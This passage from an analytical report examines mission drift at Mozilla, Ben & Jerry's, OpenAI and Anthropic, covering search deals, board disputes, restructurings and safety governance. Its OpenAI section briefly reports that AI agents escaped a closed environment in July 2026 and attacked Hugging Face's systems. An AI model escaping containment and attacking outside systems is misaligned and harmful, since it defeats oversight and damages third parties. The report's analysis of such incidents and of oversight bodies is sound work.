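The foundation's own work depends on search money too. In 2023 it received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla businesses, and $7.8 million in donations and grants, according to Mozilla. Like Hershey's trustees, its directors have a financial interest in the company they oversee. If they made the corporation give up Google's money, they would also cut the foundation's budget.

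### The decisions that critics call drift

Firefox promises privacy, but unless users change a setting, it sends their searches to Google, which makes its money from targeted advertising. Mozilla Foundation's *The State of Mozilla Annual Report, 2009* (2010) said that its mission and development process were "completely unrelated" to Google's payments and that it did not clear its plans with Google. Mozilla left Google for Yahoo in December 2014 under a five-year contract, but ended that deal early and returned to Google in 2017. This shows that Mozilla could change its customer, but not that it could manage without one. The arrangement is a serious compromise but not much of a change, since Mozilla has had search deals since 2004.

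Mozilla moved into advertising partly to earn income that did not come from search. It put sponsored links on Firefox's new-tab page in 2014, and in 2017 it bought Pocket, an app for saving articles that also showed sponsored stories. In 2024 it bought Anonym, an advertising company founded by two former Meta executives. Mozilla argued that advertising pays for much of the free web, so someone should build a version that reveals less about each person.

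That is a reasonable case for Anonym, but a weaker defense of Firefox's test, in July 2024, of a way for advertisers to measure whether their ads worked. Mozilla switched it on without asking users, and the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority. Mozilla replied that the system hid individuals' behavior from advertisers, and one of its senior engineers said it would have been hard to explain well enough for users to make an informed choice. But Mozilla promises people control over their data, so it should have let them decide.

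Mozilla's language has also become more commercial. In its 2010 report, Mozilla said it did not measure success in dollars. Its *Building a balanced portfolio* reports that Mozilla was on track to beat its targets for revenue and EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). This fits the charge of drift, but it is only a change in vocabulary.

In late October 2024, the Mozilla Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programs divisions (Del Valle, 2024, *Mozilla is eliminating its advocacy division*). A spokesman said the foundation was reorganizing to become more agile and that advocacy would remain central to its work. Lack of money is not a convincing explanation for the cuts. Mozilla had described the foundation's financial outlook as strong, and the group as a whole had net assets of $1.2 billion at the end of 2022, according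 to the Mozilla Foundation. But a court had ruled against Google less than three months before the layoffs, so Mozilla had good reason to save in case it lost the search deal.

In February 2025 Mozilla introduced Firefox's first formal terms of use, which included a broad license to use information that people typed into the browser. Mozilla also deleted a statement that it had never sold users' personal data and never would. After an outcry, it rewrote the license and explained that some laws, including California's, define a "sale" of data so broadly that it could no longer safely make the old promise. It acknowledged that it shared some data with partners to keep Firefox commercially viable, and said that it removed identifying details or combined many users' data before sharing it.

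The legal explanation is plausible, and the new wording did not by itself change what Firefox collected. But the law was a problem for Mozilla partly because its advertising business involved sharing data. The deleted promise is therefore better evidence that Mozilla had already started sharing data than that it was taking a new direction.

**AI products.** In its annual report for 2025, Mozilla called on supporters to do for AI what it had done for the web. Mozilla quotes Mark Surman, the foundation's president, as saying that the alternative was to "let Big AI define how the internet works in the future". In December 2025, the corporation's new chief executive said that Firefox would become an AI browser. Many users objected, and Mozilla promised a switch to turn off all the AI features. Mozilla also said it planned to make the AI tools in Thunderbird, its email program, optional and private.

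Mozilla's move into AI looks more like adaptation than drift. If people come to use the internet mainly through AI assistants, a group that wants to keep the internet open can hardly ignore them. It is harder to say whether Mozilla can influence AI with a small fraction of its rivals' money, and whether the effort will take engineers away from Firefox.

### Decisions that cost advertisers money

Mozilla has also taken steps that a company controlled by Google would probably have avoided. In 2019 Firefox began blocking many tracking cookies by default. These small files let advertisers follow people from one website to another. In 2022 Firefox also confined each site's cookies to that site. Google planned for years to remove tracking cookies from its Chrome browser, then abandoned the plan.

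Support for ad blockers is a stronger test, because ad blockers can remove the search ads that pay for Google's deal with Mozilla. Google changed Chrome's extension rules, which disabled the most powerful blockers, including the full version of uBlock Origin. Firefox adopted the new rules but also kept the old ones, so those blockers still work in Firefox. This may also help Mozilla commercially, since people who care about ad blocking are among the most likely to choose Firefox.

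Mozilla has opposed Google on standards too. In 2023 Google's engineers proposed a system that would let websites check whether a visitor's browser and device were trustworthy. Mozilla objected that websites could use the system to shut out browsers they did not recognize. Google dropped the proposal after wide criticism.

Mozilla compromised on another standard in 2014, when it agreed to support software that stops people from copying films. It disliked the technology, whose closed code conflicts with its open-source principles, but feared that users would leave if Firefox could not play Netflix. Mozilla would have faced that risk with any source of income, so Google's payments don't explain the decision.

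### What Mozilla told the court

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on other companies' browsers and phones. When the US Justice Department then asked him to ban such payments, Mozilla opposed the ban.

Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Muhlheim said that losing this money would force deep cuts, which would make Firefox worse, drive away more users, and perhaps eventually put it out of business. He doubted that Microsoft would pay as much if Google were not allowed to bid.

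This testimony is the best evidence that dependence on one customer affected Mozilla's position on a public question. Mozilla, an organization devoted to an open internet, argued that a monopolist should be allowed to keep making payments that had helped protect its monopoly. Its defense was that banning the payments would help competition in search by destroying competition in browsers. Firefox runs on Mozilla's own engine, the code that turns a web page's instructions into what people see on the screen, while nearly every other widely used browser relies on an engine led by Google or Apple. Mozilla's argument is good, and it might have made it even without a financial interest, but nobody can know because it has had that interest for two decades.

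Mehta largely accepted the warning. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let Google keep paying for default positions because a ban could severely harm companies that relied on the money. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The ruling preserved Mozilla's main source of income but made it less secure, since Mozilla can no longer count on several years of payments at a time.

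### How much is drift, and how much is loss of users?

Mozilla's decline is mostly a loss of users. Firefox's share of traffic had already fallen from 34% to about 4% by 2022, before the ad-measurement test, the closure of the advocacy division and the new terms of use, so they cannot have caused that fall. Part of it reflects the spread of smartphones, on which few people use Firefox. But Firefox's share on desktop computers also fell, from about 31% in 2010 to the 6.1% that Neowin's *Statcounter* (2025) gives for December 2024.

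The main cause was probably competition from companies that control how people reach the internet. Google launched Chrome in 2008 and advertised it on its own search page. Apple, Google and Microsoft now preinstall their own browsers on phones and computers that run their operating systems. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) points out that Firefox has no such advantage, but wrongly claims that no operating system includes Firefox, when many versions of Linux do. Mozilla also made mistakes, including an expensive attempt to build a phone operating system.

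Firefox's decline has slowed. TechnologyChecker, using data from the internet company Cloudflare, found that Firefox had 3.65% of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.85% a year earlier. Its desktop share fell from 8.0% to 7.4%. StatCounter, which also measures web traffic, showed a much sharper fall, from 5.88% in June 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026, but Mozilla's own count of monthly users was largely stable (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The May figure was probably unreliable, since StatCounter showed Firefox at about 6% of desktop traffic again by September.

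Mozilla has drifted from its mission, but to a lesser extent. The clearest examples are that it tested ad measurement on users without their agreement and closed its advocacy division. Both changed what Mozilla did, and neither was necessary to keep Firefox running. The advertising business as a whole is harder to judge, because Mozilla entered it partly to depend less on Google, and the business brought commercial pressure of its own.

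Mozilla's lack of shareholders also did not stop its managers from being paid well out of the search money. Baker, then the corporation's chief executive, received about $6.9 million in 2022. Mozilla has defended its executives' pay by comparing it with higher pay at other technology companies, but those companies, unlike the corporation, are not owned by charities.

There is no public evidence that Google ever told Mozilla what to do. Google has no votes and cannot dismiss a director, as a majority of shareholders could, but it can decline to renew the contract, and Mozilla's managers know this. Full ownership by a charity protected Mozilla from a takeover and from demands for dividends, and probably made it easier to block trackers and keep ad blockers working, but it could not give Mozilla a second customer willing to pay as much as Google.

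## Did Ben and Jerry's independent board protect its social mission?

Ben & Jerry's independent board seems to have protected the ice-cream maker's social mission for about twenty years. It then lost its first open fight with the owner in 2022, and by January 2026 its independent directors were gone. Unlike Mozilla, which has no outside investors, Ben & Jerry's belonged to Unilever, a consumer goods group whose shareholders expected a profit. The board's job was to restrain that owner. Fried and Reiter know of only two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, where guardians can override investors whose interests conflict so sharply with the mission.

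### The deal of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978. They kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984, but by 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak and possible buyers had taken an interest. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to share control with Ben and Jerry's board.

| Matter | Who had the main say |
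|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
| Social mission | The board |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block decisions that harmed the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one with the chief executive, and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief from the directors' side, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the deal as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

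The board had less power than its majority suggests. It could block some of the chief executive's decisions, but it could not easily carry out its own because all the staff worked for the chief executive. The limits of its authority were also vague. The company's articles described a "progressive, nonpartisan social mission" to meet human needs and eliminate injustice, locally and internationally. The merger agreement let the company's objectives evolve if they stayed consistent with its historical mission. This wording was so broad that a director could use it to justify almost any cause, and an owner could nearly always find grounds to object.

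### Two quiet decades

Until 2021 the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The board put out flavors supporting Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. Its members say they also resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ones out of the ice cream.

The best evidence that the board made a difference is the board's account of a dispute in which the social mission conflicted with money and Unilever gave way. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and that Unilever then agreed to keep the plant open.

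But that account comes from the directors' own court filings, which they wrote to show that their authority was real. Closing a plant is also not among the decisions the board could block. Unilever may have backed down because it feared a public dispute in the brand's home state. If so, the board's power to embarrass Unilever mattered more than its legal rights.

The peace between the board and Unilever may also have lasted because the mission seldom cost Unilever much. Political flavors are cheap to make and suit the brand. Van den Hoek (2025) argues in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note in a New York University law journal, that Ben & Jerry's political image helped drive its early commercial success. Still, Fried and Reiter report that the directors more than once considered suing Unilever.

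### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. An amendment to Zinger's license that October excluded the territories, but he kept selling there.

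On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would let the license expire at the end of 2022 because sales in the territories were "inconsistent with our values". The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had inserted that promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly accused Unilever of breaking the merger agreement. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Ben & Jerry's could probably not have left the territories without leaving Israel.

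Supporters saw the decision as a stand for Palestinian rights. Critics, including leaders of both main American parties, objected to such boycotts as unfair to Israel. More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six, including New York, Florida and Texas, told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

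In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued the next month, arguing that Unilever could not do this without their consent. They also said Unilever had frozen their pay to pressure them. A judge refused to stop the sales because the directors had not offered enough evidence, according to KERO's *Ben & Jerry's loses bid to stop ice cream sales*.

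The two sides settled in December 2022, so no court decided whether the transfer broke the agreement. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, which supported boycotting Israel, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

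### How the independent directors lost their seats

In March 2024 Unilever announced that it would separate its whole ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's. The directors sued again that November. They said Unilever had four times stopped the brand from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza (Fortune, 2024) and had threatened to dismantle the board. They later added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Donald Trump and forced out the brand's chief executive for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned.

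In 2025 the dispute spread to funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity whose trustees included two of the independent directors. Unilever stopped Ben & Jerry's payments to the foundation, which had reached about $5 million a year, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. According to Reuters (2026), an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls, but the foundation disputes this and says earlier audits had raised no such concerns.

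The separation took effect in December 2025, when The Magnum Ice Cream Company became the new owner. At the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others. The bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors left rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported six departures from a board of eight, leaving two members linked to the parent company and Unilever.

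The former directors call this a removal, which the merger agreement forbade without their consent. Magnum replies that the directors had become "ineligible", according to BakeryandSnacks' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). If a court accepts that distinction, the ban on removing directors will have protected very little, because an owner could write new eligibility rules that the current directors fail.

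In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his main reason, which was that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The merger agreement lets the company itself ask a court to stop a breach, but the owner chooses the company's chief executive. On the judge's reading, the owner therefore has a great deal of influence over whether anyone enforces most of its promises about the mission.

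Two claims about missed payments under the 2022 settlement survived in full. The directors may also challenge the new eligibility rules, Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. That experience does not make them independent, and the former directors argue that only independent directors may choose new ones. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's claim that the company added them improperly. The company says it followed the merger agreement.

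As of December 2026, the dispute continues, and the foundation plans to suspend its work at the end of the month unless it wins in court. Magnum says that it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation and that the foundation has received $60 million from it and Unilever to date, according to Just Food (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, while Magnum accuses her of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair. Cohen has been trying to buy the company back. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the brand's sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of the year.

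### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff who own shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, so they have little reason to worry about what their decisions cost. A company also cannot reward them for benefiting society, because that goal is too open-ended. They are therefore free to take up a cause that harms investors, and nothing ensures that their actions will help the cause.

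Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble", and think it happened at Ben & Jerry's. The directors wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the territories. Zinger had held a license that could expire, but after the directors acted, he owned the rights and could sell there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, and think a repeat is less likely at Anthropic because of its investor termination right.

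Fried discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. He does not identify the arbitration or the side that hired him. The paper also takes a side in the political argument, describing Mittal as "anti-Israel". Both facts are reasons to check the paper's claims about harm carefully, though neither refutes its reasoning.

The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is mostly persuasive. They could reply that the brand is now less tied to the sales they objected to, because Zinger did not get the English trademarks. They also won promises of about $25 million for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter treat these payments as money the directors extracted from Unilever for favored recipients, but the directors would count them as part of the mission. Even so, the payments did not achieve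 what the board set out to do in 2021.

It is less clear that the directors failed because they had too much power. They believed that nobody could transfer the brand's rights without their consent, but Unilever did so anyway. A stronger board might have blocked the transfer, at a higher cost to Unilever. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The case better supports the narrower claim that guardians who can start a fight with the owner but cannot win it may leave their cause worse off.

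### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period around the Ben & Jerry's announcement. That was roughly 6% of the company's value of about $150 billion. But they note that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time. The news report they cite for the fall was published three days after the announcement, and its headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

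Fried and Reiter do not present an event study, which could try to separate the two by looking at the days between the Ben & Jerry's news and the results. Without one, the dispute could account for anything from a small fraction to a large part of the loss. Unilever's total loss was far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, as they claim, but they have not shown that the part caused by the dispute was.

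The state divestments were also small relative to Unilever's size. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of the company. When a fund sells, another investor buys, so the sale does little lasting harm unless it convinces other investors that profits will suffer. The states' decisions brought bad publicity and may have lost Unilever some business, but nobody has estimated how much.

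Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The headline of the article they cite links his exit to Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of the drug maker GSK and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to his exit, but it was hardly the main reason.

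It is also unclear whether the dispute led Unilever to separate its ice-cream business. Unilever described the separation as a way to win back shareholders' confidence, and it included brands such as Magnum and Wall's, which had no board like Ben and Jerry's. Fried and Reiter say only that Unilever may have been motivated in part by a wish to escape the directors. Unilever certainly paid for lawyers and settlements, and its managers spent years dealing with the dispute, but the public evidence does not show that it cost the company billions.

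### Did the board's formal powers hold?

Van den Hoek judges the board's design more favorably. Her note compares ways of protecting a mission after a sale and finds that formal control, such as the independent directors' majority, proved "surprisingly resilient" at Ben & Jerry's, while contractual promises about the owner's conduct were much weaker. Events up to 2024 fit this finding. Unilever could dispute what the social mission covered, reject a donation or delay a statement, but for nearly 25 years it did not change who sat on the board.

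The note appeared in spring 2025, and the independent directors lost their seats the following winter. Their formal control lasted longer than the contractual promises, but it failed quickly once the owner was willing to rewrite the rules on who could serve. Formal control also differed less from those promises than it seemed to, because the directors' protection against removal was partly a promise in the merger agreement. Van den Hoek's claim that the 2000 sale was the decisive moment is better supported. After the sale, the founders and directors depended on an owner that had agreed to restraints but could later find them too burdensome.

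The August 2026 ruling partly supports both halves of her argument. The part of the governance claim that survived concerns who may sit on the board, which is a question of formal control. Claims based on the broad promises to respect the mission mostly failed because the directors had no right to sue over them. But the claims about missed payments, which rest on a contract, also survived. As with the spending promises at the Detroit Medical Center, a promise of a stated sum is easier to enforce than a promise to look after a mission. Unilever and Magnum had agreed that the payment claims could go ahead for now, so the survival of those claims is only a small victory.

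### What each side counts as the mission

The former directors see activism as the core of the mission, and think the board decides what the mission requires today. They point out that before the sale the company campaigned on Cold War spending, the Gulf War and gay rights. On this view, an owner that blocks a statement on Gaza has caused the company to drift from its mission. Cohen describes the issue as whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

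The owners say that the parent company has ultimate authority and that the mission must remain nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). They also say that Ben & Jerry's has always had three missions, which are good ice cream, financial returns and social progress. The current chief executive, Jochanan Senf, points to fair trade ingredients, support for refugees in Britain and a campaign against hate in Europe. Brady reports that Senf also wants to measure whether the company's farmers are better off. The brand has not given up politics altogether, since Senf has spoken publicly about democracy and the US midterm elections.

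Fried and Reiter side with the owners. They argue that the historical mission was about sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients, and that the company had sold ice cream in Israel for decades. Their list is too narrow, given the company's earlier campaigns and the reference to international injustice in the articles. Neither side can rely much on the word "nonpartisan", because taking a position on a foreign conflict need not mean supporting a political party, and a flavor celebrating Obama's presidency was arguably more partisan than the 2021 decision.

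The clearest changes in conduct since 2021 are the loss of the foundation's funding and, if the directors' allegations are true, tighter control over political statements. There is no comparable evidence that the company has abandoned fair trade or treats its farmers worse. A replacement foundation could restore the money but might be less independent. The current foundation gives $600,000 a year to causes in Vermont, and Seven Days reports that one recipient is Migrant Justice, a farmworkers' group that has publicly pressured Ben & Jerry's. A foundation that answered to Magnum would have less reason to support such a group.

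## What has happened to the missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI?

OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened important safety promises under commercial pressure, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status after about a year. But Anthropic also refused Pentagon terms that it considered dangerous, and two state attorneys general helped keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. Legal structure explains less of what these companies did than one might expect. OpenAI's conduct began to change while a nonprofit board had full control, and Anthropic's most important decisions seem to have been made by its leaders rather than its guardians.

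Fan and Nguyen, two legal scholars, trace the unusual structures at all three companies to concern about AI safety. Those structures now have little in common.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporation | In Delaware since October 2025 | In Delaware since 2021 | In Nevada from 2023 to 2024 |
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders normally decide the rest | Its owner, SpaceX |
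| Guardians' financial stake | The foundation owns about 26% | None | No guardians |
| Stock market | Filed a confidential draft in June 2026 | Listed in November 2026 | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

### OpenAI under its nonprofit board

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its application for tax exemption, it said its goal was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (quoted in Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). The founders also said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

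Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion, with any excess going to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if the company became enormously profitable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says the size of the cap is not transparent.

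OpenAI's charter made a more demanding promise, that OpenAI would stop competing with another project that cared about safety, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI itself would decide when a project had met that condition, and it has never publicly said that one has.

OpenAI's conduct changed well before its legal form did. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. It had already said in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. But secrecy also protected its products from rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

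OpenAI's broken promise about computing power is clearer evidence of drift. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, called Superalignment, that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. Both team leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and said its other research groups would take on the work. A nonprofit board had full legal control of the company throughout this period.

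### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

That board has used its most important power once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote, but Altman was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had removed Altman lost their seats.

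Many of those employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, argues that the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. The crisis fits that argument well, because OpenAI's structure gave investors no votes but could not stop employees and a powerful business partner from threatening to take the company's work elsewhere. Money was probably not the employees' only motive, since the board had failed to explain its decision to them.

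It is less certain that the mission was at stake. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. That board had taken office as part of Altman's return, which is a reason not to treat the review as conclusive. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. Both accounts could be right, because a board needs honest information from the chief executive to judge whether a product is safe.

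### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in return for shares, which would fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

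In October 2025, OpenAI completed a different plan, which made the company a Delaware public benefit corporation and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that this power comes from a special Class N share, separate from the 26% stake. The foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board.

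The attorneys general also obtained conditions that go beyond ordinary PBC law. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did.

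But the restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the cap, and it now has ordinary shares and a right to more if the company's value rises far enough. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many good competitors. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors, as the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank could have halved its planned investment of about $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. This is a clear case of a funder shaping an organization's structure, though the attorneys general limited the change.

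OpenAI describes the result as a stronger nonprofit. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and the foundation planned to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, far more than the old nonprofit could have spent. But the foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion when it goes public, as Bracy thinks possible, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. Aprill says of the directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

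OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

### The loss of the word "safely"

In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024 described the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by campaigners who oppose the company's restructuring, treats the deletion as evidence that OpenAI has given up on safety.

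The deletion of "safely" is weak evidence by itself. The 2016 goal that Lévesque quotes did not include it either, and the new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter. Critics have paid less attention to the loss of the words about financial return, which is arguably more revealing. Those words were already hard to defend for a company raising tens of billions of dollars, so removing them brought the mission statement into line with what OpenAI was already doing.

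### The first year under the new conditions

California's conditions gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sits only on the foundation's board. The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, so if the foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board they also sit on.

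The committee's power to stop a release is OpenAI's most promising safeguard, but it is not part of the ordinary process for approving a model. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can change that decision only by stepping in. *OpenAI Report Card* cites other critics' doubts about whether a few part-time directors can do this job. Outsiders would also struggle to judge how well the committee works because, as Aprill points out, companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

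The committee's job became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI reported several other safety incidents and set up a process for disclosing them. It also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with measures including shutdown controls and independent audits. The state's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack.

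*OpenAI Report Card* connects the attack to OpenAI's decision shortly beforehand to dissolve its Preparedness team, which had worked on severe risks. The timing is troubling, but it does not show that the team would have prevented the attack. The campaigners also count four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved, and in one place say that all four closed after the restructuring. But OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October, a year or more before the restructuring. The closures therefore suggest a trend that began before the restructuring and continued after it. OpenAI has described some of the closures as reorganizations, so knowing how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety would be more informative than counting closed teams.

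The campaigners also accuse OpenAI's leaders of conflicts of interest. Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that Altman owned stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI. About two months after California set its conditions, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, another board member and OpenAI's president all held shares in Cerebras. Those holdings give the two directors another financial reason to favor OpenAI's expansion, on top of the foundation's stake, though they do not prove that OpenAI overpaid.

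OpenAI thus met the condition that was easiest to check, as HCA did when it kept services open at Mission Health, but it is much harder to establish whether the foundation puts its mission first. Bracy, whose coalition of nonprofits campaigns against the restructuring, points out that the company's articles do not define the "safety and security decisions" reserved to the foundation. So a dispute over a dangerous but very profitable model might begin with an argument about whether the foundation had the right to decide.

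### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The company's mission guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays no dividends but generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

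The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, so they don't face the temptation that OpenAI's foundation does. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees are distinguished and probably hard to intimidate, but none of the four made a career in AI safety, so they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

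Their influence is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can advise the company, but its main power is to choose directors.

The trust has been slow to use even that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists the directors as of 7 October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected one director, and the trust had elected three. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its appointees held only half of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The structure allowed the trust to restore its majority by filling the empty seat,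 but the trust had failed to do so.

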